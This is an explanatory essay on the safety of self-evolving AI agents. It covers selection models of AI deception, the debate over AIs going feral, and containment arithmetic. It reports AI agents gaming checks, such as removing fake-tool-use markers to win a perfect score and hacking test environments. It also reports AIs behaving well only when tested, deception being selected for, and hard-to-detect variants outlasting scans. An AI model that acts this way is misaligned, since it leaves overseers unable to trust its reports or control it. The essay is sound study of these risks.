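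*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that had changed themselves with unchanged copies. The changed assistants completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. The safety results greatly exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged copies would pass and the changed assistants would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged copies 24%. Even this smaller gap may be inflated, since the researchers kept revising the tests to bring out a difference. Some of the failures did have clear causes. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request, instead of by default.

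Unsafe behaviour that an agent picks up once can also persist. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. In all 21 combinations of agent and method they tested, the agents saved unsafe procedures after completing unsafe tasks. In 15 of them, the harm recurred in a later session when the user asked for something harmless.

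Most of this evidence concerns memory, skills and prompts, and less of it concerns coding agents that rewrite their own programs. Liu and colleagues did not carry out a dedicated safety audit of their agents, which made some of the largest gains on programming benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about whether such losses are inevitable. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a group of AI agents that continues to evolve in complete isolation cannot keep its safety unchanged. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a self-modifying system can stay safe without human input. The experiments by So and colleagues suggest that the answer depends heavily on what the selection rule measures and which parts the agent can edit.

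### Creativity against control

Restricting the search to results people can predict would defeat much of its purpose, as Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. People use open-ended search because they hope for ideas that no designer would have had, and the more tightly they specify acceptable results in advance, the fewer surprises remain. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to having a central agency decide what every scientist works on, which would prevent some dangerous discoveries but also many useful ones.

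Control is harder in open-ended search partly because the designer works indirectly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who wants a simulated world to produce general intelligence may instead reward survival or novelty and hope that intelligence emerges, as it did from natural selection. Ecoffet and colleagues liken this designer to the regulator of an economy. Agents that learn may also acquire goals that match neither the rewards nor the designer's hopes.

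They don't regard every mismatch as bad. Humans pursue more than reproduction, and much of what they value, such as art and justice, would not exist if natural selection had perfectly controlled their goals. This is a fair point about human history, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI that departs from its designers' goals will end up with better ones.

Researchers could test how predictable open-ended search is by running a search for a while, copying its state, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. If the copies ended up with similar results, people could predict at least the broad outcome. Biologists have long asked whether evolution on Earth would produce something like humans again if it started over, and the evidence so far is mixed.

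Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that people can shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. Interventions in whole ecosystems have gone worse. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

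How much control reduces performance depends on how precisely people know what to protect. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's matrix kernel even though it could not change the mathematics. In their simulated computer service, So and colleagues measured the loss directly. Freezing the most important safeguard kept every run protected and lowered task success by 5 percentage points. A more general rule, which required the agent to stay safe even if any single safeguard failed, also protected every run but lowered success by 35 points.

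In open-ended search, people often don't know in advance which restrictions they will need. POET's obstacle courses were fairly predictable because POET could vary only a few of their features, but the same limit ruled out entirely new kinds of task. Removing the limit would require people to supervise tasks they had not foreseen. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that suit an early stage of a search may stop working later, so people would have to keep updating them.

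### Are evolved systems harder to understand than other AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued against evolved designs in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Evolved code usually does what the score rewards under test conditions, but it may also do something else. Yudkowsky considered this unacceptable for an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself, because it would have to preserve its goal exactly through every rewrite. If each rewrite had even a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, its chance of surviving 300 rewrites would be $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$.

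Networks trained by gradient descent are opaque too. Their developers also choose an objective, let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers, and then judge the result largely by its behaviour. In the same paper, Yudkowsky criticises neural networks for their opacity and favours designs that people understand. But leading AI systems are now gradient-trained networks, so avoiding evolution would not make them transparent. When a network has a familiar architecture, the choice between evolution and gradient descent to set its weights probably makes only a modest difference to how well people can understand it.

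The reply is weaker when a search invents new architectures. People who study one transformer can reuse many of their methods on the next, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that existing methods often suit only particular kinds of network and need a lot of manual analysis. They compare understanding a newly evolved architecture to neuroscience, which has yet to reverse-engineer the human brain.

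## What does the mathematics of selection say about AIs that design their successors?

Selection makes a population better at whatever gets its members copied, but only if offspring resemble their parents closely enough. Biologists worked out the mathematics of this for organisms, whose mutations are mostly small. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) extends it to AIs that design their own successors and may have little in common with them. In this model, fitness can fall indefinitely unless the process keeps copies of successful versions. If fitness does rise to its maximum, deception rises too wherever deceiving the evaluators gets an AI copied more.

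### The Price equation

In this mathematics, the fitness of a type is the average number of offspring it leaves. Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $f_i$, while $\bar f$ is the mean fitness of the whole population. Let $z_i$ be any measurable trait of that type, such as its speed or its honesty, and let $z_i'$ be the average of the trait among its offspring. A fraction $x_i f_i / \bar f$ of the next generation has a parent of type $i$, so the new average of the trait is

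$$\bar z_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}\, z_i'$$

Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives the Price equation, named after George Price:

$$\bar z_{\text{new}} - \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f} + \sum_i \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The average of a trait changes for two reasons. Types with more of the trait may leave more offspring (the first term), and offspring may differ from their parents (the second term).

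The trait can be fitness itself. If every copy is exact, the second term is zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

$$\bar f_{\text{new}} - \bar f = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \geq 0$$

This is a version of Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. Mean fitness rises as long as the types differ in fitness, and stops when only the fittest type is left.

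If two types have equal shares and fitness 2 and 1, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so after one generation of exact copying the mean rises by $0.25/1.5 \approx 0.17$, to 1.67. If 30% of the fitter type's offspring instead belong to the weaker type, the two-thirds of the new generation with a parent of the fitter type are on average 0.3 less fit than that parent. The second term is therefore $-\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = -0.2$, and the mean falls from 1.5 to 1.47. It eventually settles at 1.4, where the gain from selection and the loss from mutation cancel.

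Fisher's theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that selection causes. Mutation can easily outweigh that change, so the theorem does not prove that mean fitness always rises, though many people have misread it that way.

### Survival of the flattest

When mutations are frequent, the fittest type can even disappear. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, multiply a type's fitness by the share of its offspring that haven't mutated, and call the result its replacement rate. One of their examples has a fast type with fitness 3 and a robust type with fitness 2. Mutation costs the fast type twice as large a share of its offspring. If the robust type loses a share $\mu$, the replacement rates are

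$$3(1 - 2\mu) \quad \text{and} \quad 2(1 - \mu)$$

At $\mu = 0.1$, the fast type outcompetes the robust type, 2.4 to 1.8. At $\mu = 0.3$, it loses, 1.2 to 1.4, and dies out, even though each fast individual still leaves more offspring than a robust one. The outcome switches at $\mu = 0.25$.

Biologists picture fitness as height in a landscape where similar designs lie close together. The fast type sits on a high, narrow peak, so most of its mutated offspring land far below it. The robust type sits on a lower, broader peak, where mutations do less damage. This is why researchers call the effect "survival of the flattest".

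Experiments have confirmed that slower copiers can beat faster ones when the mutation rate is high enough. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs, with one population in each pair evolving at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the population with the lower mutation rate produced programs that copied themselves more than 1.5 times as fast as their counterparts. When the two kinds competed at increasing mutation rates, the slower copiers eventually won in all 12 pairs. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) reports the same result for two populations of a real virus. The faster population won under normal conditions, but the one more robust to mutation won once the dose of a mutation-causing drug was high enough.

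The penalty for a narrow peak grows quickly with the number of ways in which a design can vary. For a bell-shaped peak of height $f_{\max}$ in $d$ dimensions, Harris's formula for the long-run growth per generation simplifies to

$$f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{r + \sqrt{r^2 + 4}}\right)^{d}$$

Here $r$ is the typical size of a mutation divided by the width of the peak. In two dimensions, a population on a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation has a growth rate of 3.8, while one on a peak of height 6 that is ten times as wide has a growth rate of 5.4. In ten dimensions, the rates are 0.08 and 3.6, so the population on the higher peak would shrink by more than 90% each generation.

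*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating the flattest as the opposite of the fittest, because robustness is part of fitness when mutations are frequent. That seems right, and it means that the number of offspring a design leaves is not enough to predict whether it will last.

### A tree of programs

In most evolutionary models, the researcher decides how offspring differ from their parents. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) instead used the networks' own copying errors as the mutations. They evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations, and each network learned to classify images and to copy its own blueprint. The blueprint also set how much of the training went into copying, so the mutation rate evolved too.

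An AI that designs its successor has far more influence over the result than a network that miscopies a few bits. Harris models this as follows:

1. A program $m$ proposes a successor, which is program $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$. These probabilities depend only on how program $m$ works, so people cannot set them.
2. People decide how much computing to give to the successors of $m$. This amount is its fitness, $f_m$.
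3. The successors run, propose successors of their own, and so on.

Harris assumes that evolution never returns to an earlier program, because the number of possible programs is practically infinite. The possible histories therefore form a tree that keeps branching. If a program proposes an exact copy of itself, the copy counts as a new point on the tree with the same fitness.

To measure long-run success, start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. Each generation multiplies this total by the mean fitness of the descendants alive at the time. The *lineage exponent* is the average growth factor per generation in the long run:

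$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice the size of B's. After three, B's is larger, at $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ against 3. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's lineage eventually makes up almost the whole population. The Huxley-Gödel Machine applies a similar idea in practice when it judges coding agents by their descendants. (The limit doesn't exist for every lineage, because fitness can swing up and down in ever longer cycles. Harris then works with upper and lower limits.)

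A program's lineage exponent can never exceed that of its ancestors, because its descendants are their descendants too. Harris gives the example of a tree in which every program has one better and one worse successor, and each step changes fitness by half as much as the step before. The first program has fitness 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Fitness approaches 2 if a lineage always takes the better branch. Taking the worse branch once permanently lowers that limit, to 1 if it happens at the first step and to about 1.998 if it happens at the tenth. Even in the second case, the lineage's share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing, although the best lineages outgrow it by only about 0.1% per generation.

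### When does fitness rise?

Without further assumptions, fitness in Harris's model need not rise. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, which is half as fit as its parent. Only one type exists at a time, so the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect. The second term of the Price equation then accounts for the whole change in fitness, and the AIs' own designs determine that term.

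A capable AI could design a successor worse than itself because it misjudges the design or because a worse successor may be a necessary step towards a much better one. Performance dipped twice in the lineage that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent.

One remedy is to require every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. People could arrange this by making each program propose itself as one of its successors. Harris calls this requirement *$\eta$-preservation* and proves that it keeps the long-run average growth factor at or above $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the highest fitness that any program descended from the first one can reach or approach. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $f^* = 10$, this lower bound is 1. Mean fitness can still swing up and down forever, though.

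The stronger condition is *$\eta$-locking*. Every program must have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that under this condition, if $f^*$ is finite, mean fitness converges to $f^*$ and almost the whole population ends up with fitness arbitrarily close to it.

This works because a locked copy can't lose what its lineage has gained. Suppose locked copies with fitness 9 fill almost the whole population, then a program with fitness 10 appears and produces a few locked copies. Even if the old copies are 100 times as numerous and all the new program's other successors are useless, the new locked copies overtake the old ones after 44 generations, since $(10/9)^{44} \approx 103$.

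The drawback of locking is that almost all the computing eventually goes to locked copies, which no longer design anything new. The theorem also sets no limit on how many generations the best design may take to appear. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Mean fitness still reaches ever higher values, but with $\eta = 0.1$, there could repeatedly be moments when close to 90% of the programs have zero fitness.

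Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate speed with a much simpler model. Each AI chooses between two actions, and the best frequency for the first action suddenly changes from 40% to 60%. One AI in 10,000 already uses the new frequency. The researchers simulated how many generations the population needs to remove 99% of the growth it loses by behaving in the old way:

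| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection among fixed behaviours | 145 |
| The same, but AIs also close 10% of the gap in each generation and pass this on | 22 |
| The same, but each AI also creates one improved variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

Directed design is far faster here partly because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction. Harris makes no such assumption, so fitness can fall in his model.

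### Do fitter AIs serve people better?

Convergence to maximum fitness is desirable only if the fittest AIs are also useful. Harris calls an AI's usefulness its utility, treats it as partly unpredictable, and writes $\mu(f)$ for the average utility of AIs with fitness $f$. If $\mu$ has no sudden jumps and utility can't fall without limit, the population's average utility converges to $\mu(f^*)$ under $\eta$-locking with bounded fitness.

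But $\mu(f^*)$ may not be the highest value of $\mu$. Suppose AIs become more useful as their score rises from 0 to 8, then less useful above 8 as they start exploiting the test. Selection still takes the population to a score of 10. The theorem guarantees that people end up with the kind of AI that scores best, even if they would have preferred one that scores lower.

If utility has no lower bound, even this guarantee fails. Say that one AI in a million does damage worth 10 million, while every other AI contributes 1. The average is

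$$0.999999 \times 1 - 0.000001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \approx -9$$

Selection may make harmful AIs rarer with each generation, but average utility can keep falling if the damage they can do is unlimited. Harris gives an example in which a single program with zero fitness makes the expected utility minus infinity.

This result matters because selection acts too late to prevent the damage. People can refuse to give computing power to a dangerous AI's successors, but by then the dangerous AI has already run. Other programs can also design new dangerous AIs in the next generation. Convergence in the long run therefore doesn't rule out an irreversible catastrophe along the way.

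### Selection for deception

Harris also models evaluators who can be fooled. Here an AI's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real usefulness and what it gains from deception. A deceptive AI with a usefulness of 8 can gain another 3 by misleading its evaluators, giving it a fitness of 11, higher than the 10 of an honest AI with a usefulness of 10.

If the two types start with equal shares, selection, the first term of the Price equation, raises the average contribution from deception from 1.5 to 1.57 in one generation, while average usefulness falls from 9 to 8.95. Even if deceivers start at 1% of the population, they are the majority after 49 generations. Deception only has to correlate with fitness for this to happen, even if nobody wants it.

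The deceiver with a usefulness of 8 also loses in the long run. Harris assumes that AIs inherit usefulness and deception independently, so an AI can appear that has a usefulness of 10 and gains 3 from deception, giving it a fitness of 13. He proves that under $\eta$-locking with bounded fitness, both contributions rise to their maximum. People would end up with very capable AIs that are also as good at deceiving them as the rewards for deception allow. If capability and deception competed for the same resources, some usefulness could be permanently lost.

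The result depends on deception increasing average fitness. If evaluators catch 10% of the deceivers in each generation and give them no computing, the deceiver with fitness 11 averages $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$ and loses to the honest AI. So a modest detection rate can reverse the selection when the gain from deception is small. But detection also favours deceivers that are harder to catch, so it may not be enough for long.

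*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides some evidence that selecting for human approval has this effect. In the study, two language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each topic, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought. The researchers then used another language model to check for five kinds of harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation.

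Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and kind of harm. In the worst case, the share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but with the other model it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In one sales experiment, false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches although the trained model won practically no more often than before, so the audience does not seem to have rewarded the false claims. The models went through one round of training rather than many generations. The findings support the direction of Harris's result but provide little evidence about its size.

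### Are objective scores safer than human judgment?

Harris provisionally advises keeping fitness bounded and basing it on a well-defined computational task, with no human judgment involved. An AI then gains nothing from charming or misleading people. He accepts that an AI may still exploit the test, but argues that this does not specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

Objective scores have a poor record, however. The coding agent that removed the markers for detecting fake tool use got a perfect score from an automatic evaluator. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites reports of frontier models using previously unknown vulnerabilities to hack the environments that test them.

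A score is also not objective just because a computer calculates it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats every agent's code as a possible attack. Its grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it without access to the expected answers or the file that holds the score. If some of the tests fail to run, the agent gets zero. Its developers also attacked the grader to find loopholes. Anyone who follows Harris's advice would need at least this much protection, because an evolving population will try far more attacks than its designers can.

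Lo and Zhao show that AIs approach a slightly wrong target just as quickly as a correct one. If the best frequency for an action is 60% but the evaluator rewards 55%, the AIs move toward 55%, which the evaluator scores as improvement, and creating more variants only gets them there sooner.

In their model, real-world results eventually correct the mistake, because AIs that already behave correctly leave more offspring. This is slow when the error is small. According to their formula, the long-run rate of correction is twice the growth advantage of the correct behaviour, so removing 99% of the remaining loss takes about

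$$\frac{\ln 100}{2\left(0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.55} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.45}\right)} \approx 450 \text{ generations}$$

If the evaluator's score alone decides which AIs get computing, as in Harris's proposal, even this slow correction is missing.

Automatic tests can also select for something very close to deception. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to play dead during tests, even though no person judged them. An AI that behaves well only when it detects a test would likewise pass an objective evaluation, and it could mislead people afterwards.

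I think Harris's advice is sound for tasks with tests that are hard to cheat, such as timing a program and checking its output. For most other work, it replaces one weakness with another. Human judgment can reward an AI for seeming useful, but people reading the code were the ones who noticed that the markers were gone. Keeping human judgment out of selection entirely would also be difficult, because a reviewer's opinion becomes part of the fitness function if an AI gets no computing after the reviewer rejects it.

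### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. The AIs in it do not communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically, so a trick can spread only from parent to offspring. If a lineage dies out, its tricks disappear unless another lineage discovers them independently. Real agents can learn from each other, as the Group-Evolving Agents did when they read about the work of other lineages. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how exploits can pass between coding agents. If exploits spread easily, they would remain in other agents after the agent that found them was removed.

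The AIs in the model also do not adjust their designs to what people do. A real AI might notice which kinds of successor get computing power and design the next one to please the evaluators, which would probably make deception evolve faster than in the model. But the people in the model do not respond to the AIs either, whereas real evaluators can change a test after they discover that an AI has cheated. The model cannot be used to predict which side would adapt faster.

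Harris also leaves out the merging of code from different lineages, which could combine useful traits but also harmful ones. He adds up the utility of individual AIs, so he can't represent harm that arises only from how they interact.

The model leaves chance out when it calculates population shares. If locked copies appear with a probability of one in a thousand, the model gives them a thousandth of each program's offspring. A real experiment with 30 offspring would usually produce no locked copies, and could lose its best design by accident. Bull and colleagues note that in organisms, too, random events eventually eliminate the fittest type if mutation can't recreate it. People would therefore need to save good versions deliberately.

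The most important assumption is that people control the computing power. This lets them change the fitness function if they dislike the results, even if they can't predict the next design. If AIs could obtain computing power for themselves, fitness would depend on how well they obtained it, whatever people had intended. The informal argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs starts from that possibility.

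## Would evolving AIs escape human control?

Researchers on both sides of the debate about evolving AIs agree that AIs would be dangerous if they could copy themselves and find their own computers. They disagree about whether competition between companies already favours selfish AIs, whether AI development is heading towards uncontrolled copying, and whether people could contain it.

### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

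In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich trace the worry back to 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. That year, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in 2023. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs meet all three because companies build many different models, reuse designs and data from earlier ones, and drop the models that do badly.

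Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. Suppose a company can easily switch off one of its AIs, but switching off another would severely disrupt its daily operations. The second AI is more likely to survive, even if nobody chose it for being hard to remove. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law also has more options than one that must never break it, so less scrupulous companies may outcompete the others. Competition also weakens oversight, because companies that check everything their AIs do will be slower than companies that don't.

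The argument is strongest where customers can't tell a useful trait from a harmful one, because an AI that only seems helpful may then sell as well as one that is. But Lewontin's conditions establish only that some traits will spread, not that selfish ones will.

### Selection by people can favour docility

Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Hendrycks's definition of natural selection is broad enough to cover dog breeding, but he draws his conclusion about selfishness from wild species, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

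Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to show how AI differs from wild species. He places each population in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully individuals copy themselves, and another is whether small changes to a design usually have small effects. AI is far from a textbook case in several ways. Engineers often make large changes deliberately because they partly understand what the effects will be. Developers also borrow ideas from rival systems, so lines of descent merge instead of simply branching. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep, and they can reject any that seem selfish or deceitful.

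Mixing between AI lineages is not very reassuring, since bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. The argument that evolving AIs would stay under human control depends mainly on people doing the selecting.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own have gone *feral*. Today's AIs count as domesticated, but Boudry and Friederich stress that this does not make them safe. Some people breed dogs for aggression, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

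Selection by people also works only if they can recognise the traits they want to avoid. An AI might understand how people select it and hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair reply about a scheming AI, but selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any motive. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to play dead during tests, and in Harris's model deception spreads wherever it gets an AI copied more. Boudry and Friederich also say that designers would have to overlook the growing deception for many generations, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

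They do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs became feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could favour the most ruthless ones. Even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, and the result would depend on their goals.

### Tierra: parasites that nobody asked for

Researchers have studied self-replicating programs in closed computer systems for decades. The first such system, Darwin, came from Bell Labs in 1961. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contrasts these programs with evolutionary algorithms, in which a central program selects candidates at set times and keeps the population the same size. Self-replicating programs need no fitness score because those that survive longer tend to leave more copies, and their population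 can grow, shrink or die out.

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known one, Tierra, around 1990. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how he wrote a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put it into a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The copies took turns using the processor, and random errors changed some of them. Once the memory was about 80% full, a "reaper" began to delete programs, mostly old ones and ones that kept making errors.

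A program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code, which made parasites possible. Short patterns labelled the parts of each program, with 1100 for the copying routine and 1110 for the end of the program. A one-bit mutation could turn 1100 into 1110. The mutant would then read the label of its copying routine as its own end, measure its length as 45 instructions, and produce offspring of that length with no copying routine. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but they could use the copying routine of a complete program nearby, and they had only a little over half as much code to copy as a complete program did.

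Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions that the system executed. An arms race followed, with new kinds of program exploiting or resisting the earlier ones:

| Length in instructions | Kind of program | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copies itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Keeps the 45-instruction parasites from spreading |
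| 51 | New parasite | Gets round this resistance |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Takes over a parasite's processor and makes it copy the hyper-parasite |
| 61 | Cooperator | Can reproduce only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater | Sits between cooperators and takes over the processor when one passes control to the next |

Ray did not design or select for any of these strategies, but he set the rules of the environment, which influenced what evolved. When the rules for sharing the processor favoured large programs, the programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. People who control an environment can therefore push evolution in a general direction, even if they can't choose the strategies that appear.

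Ray ran Tierra only on a simulated computer with its own machine language, so that the programs could not escape. He warned that programs evolving in ordinary machine code might be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. But he thought they might not evolve much, since almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. He expected that computer viruses would still be able to copy themselves but would not be able to evolve. Broken code is a much smaller obstacle for AI agents, because a language model can propose changes to ordinary code that often work.

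### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as they do in dog breeding and AlphaEvolve. In an *ecosystem scenario*, AIs reproduce in an open environment, and fitness is whatever helps them persist and spread. Tierra's programs evolved this way, but inside a sealed system. Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards an ecosystem scenario, though they don't claim that AIs have reached one in the wild.

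They also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's ability to control how cattle reproduce. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals largely because humans have more of that ability. AIs could therefore become harder to control as they improve, even if people select every one of them.

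An AI could cause harm without being smarter than people in every way. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but evolved to manipulate mammals. It also warns that AIs could evolve much faster than organisms because they can pass on what they learn and design their own improvements. Szathmáry fears a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI replaces or dominates humans. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), life has gone through only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

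In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and the programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance doesn't come with greater ability, and that either programmers have to build it in or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

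Chess programs are good evidence that ability alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but weak evidence about whether ability erodes control, because playing better chess doesn't help a program get around any restriction. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. Coding agents, by contrast, do ordinary work with skills they would also need to copy themselves without permission, such as finding flaws in software and running programs on other machines. Greater ability may not give an AI a reason to escape, but it makes escape easier if the AI gets a reason from somewhere else, such as a criminal's instructions.

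The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say current models already show it. Boudry replies that models learn from human writing, so they produce deceptive text when the situation calls for it, much as they write love letters in a romance. He adds that AI companies train deceptive behaviour out of the next version, which lowers the behaviour's fitness.

In a reply to Boudry in July 2026, Müller and colleagues argued that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that a language model has nothing at stake. A moth's genes spread when they help it fool predators, but he says a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, because companies use people's reactions to decide which models to keep and build on. Whether the model really has a selfish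 goal also matters little for control. It matters more whether retraining removes the deception or only the kinds that are easy to detect.

### Many breeders, and benchmarks that people choose

Müller and colleagues think Boudry and Friederich put too much trust in the companies that develop AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. Even if the developer selected for docility, online platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Selfish traits could return at any of these later stages.

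Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of separate breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without a deliberate plan. He expects that AIs are less likely to all become selfish in the same way if many breeders have different aims. If criminals bred harmful AIs, he would blame the criminals' intentions for the damage, just as he blames tobacco companies for making cigarettes addictive.

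This variety does make it less likely that every AI becomes dangerous, but it can make it more likely that at least one does. Suppose that 1,000 developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing an AI that copies itself without supervision. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one release within a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

One release could be enough, because such an AI would spread by itself. Boudry finds it plausible that a release is bound to happen eventually, by accident or on purpose.

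Another disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem scenario, because its search is open-ended and its agents get better at programming. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent copies itself in the wild. He is right that this is a breeder scenario. But choosing the benchmarks does not give people full control over what evolves, as the researchers found when one lineage removed the tool-use markers.

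### Does imperfect containment breed better escapers?

Müller and colleagues warn that any attempt to control evolving AIs will select for AIs that can evade it, unless the control is 100% effective. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose a million copies of a self-copying AI are running on computers around the world, and ten of them belong to a variant that is harder to detect. In each round, a scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and then every surviving copy becomes three. After three rounds, the numbers of ordinary and hidden copies are

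$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.01 \times 3)^3 = 27 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times (0.5 \times 3)^3 \approx 34$$

The scan leaves only about 60 copies, but most of them are now the hidden kind. After 29 rounds there are more than a million copies again, nearly all of them hard to detect.

The same calculation shows that containment can succeed without being perfect. If the scan deleted 70% of the hidden copies, each would leave only $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ copies on average, and the variant would also die out. Smallpox disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone. But Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it is the only human disease people have eradicated.

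Boudry agrees that feral AIs would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he doesn't expect them to win. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and people would have well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones. He thinks the danger would be existential only if a rogue AI improved so quickly that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible.

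His comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Some viruses alter their own code, but Boudry and Friederich list most of them as programs that reproduce without any source of variation. Defenders have therefore mostly competed with the people who write viruses, not with viruses that improve by themselves. The comparison with parasites is more convincing, since a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, and feral AIs would initially need people to run power stations and make chips. But this would protect people only for as long as the AIs depended on them. According to the account from Szathmáry's institute, AIs and humans share resources, so a population of AIs that copies itself efficiently will eventually take resources that people need to survive.

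One of Boudry's readers comments that feral dogs behave much more like pets than wolves, because they inherited traits that people had selected. Feral AIs would likewise start with whatever docility their training had given them. That docility might not last, since selection would no longer preserve it unless it helped them spread.

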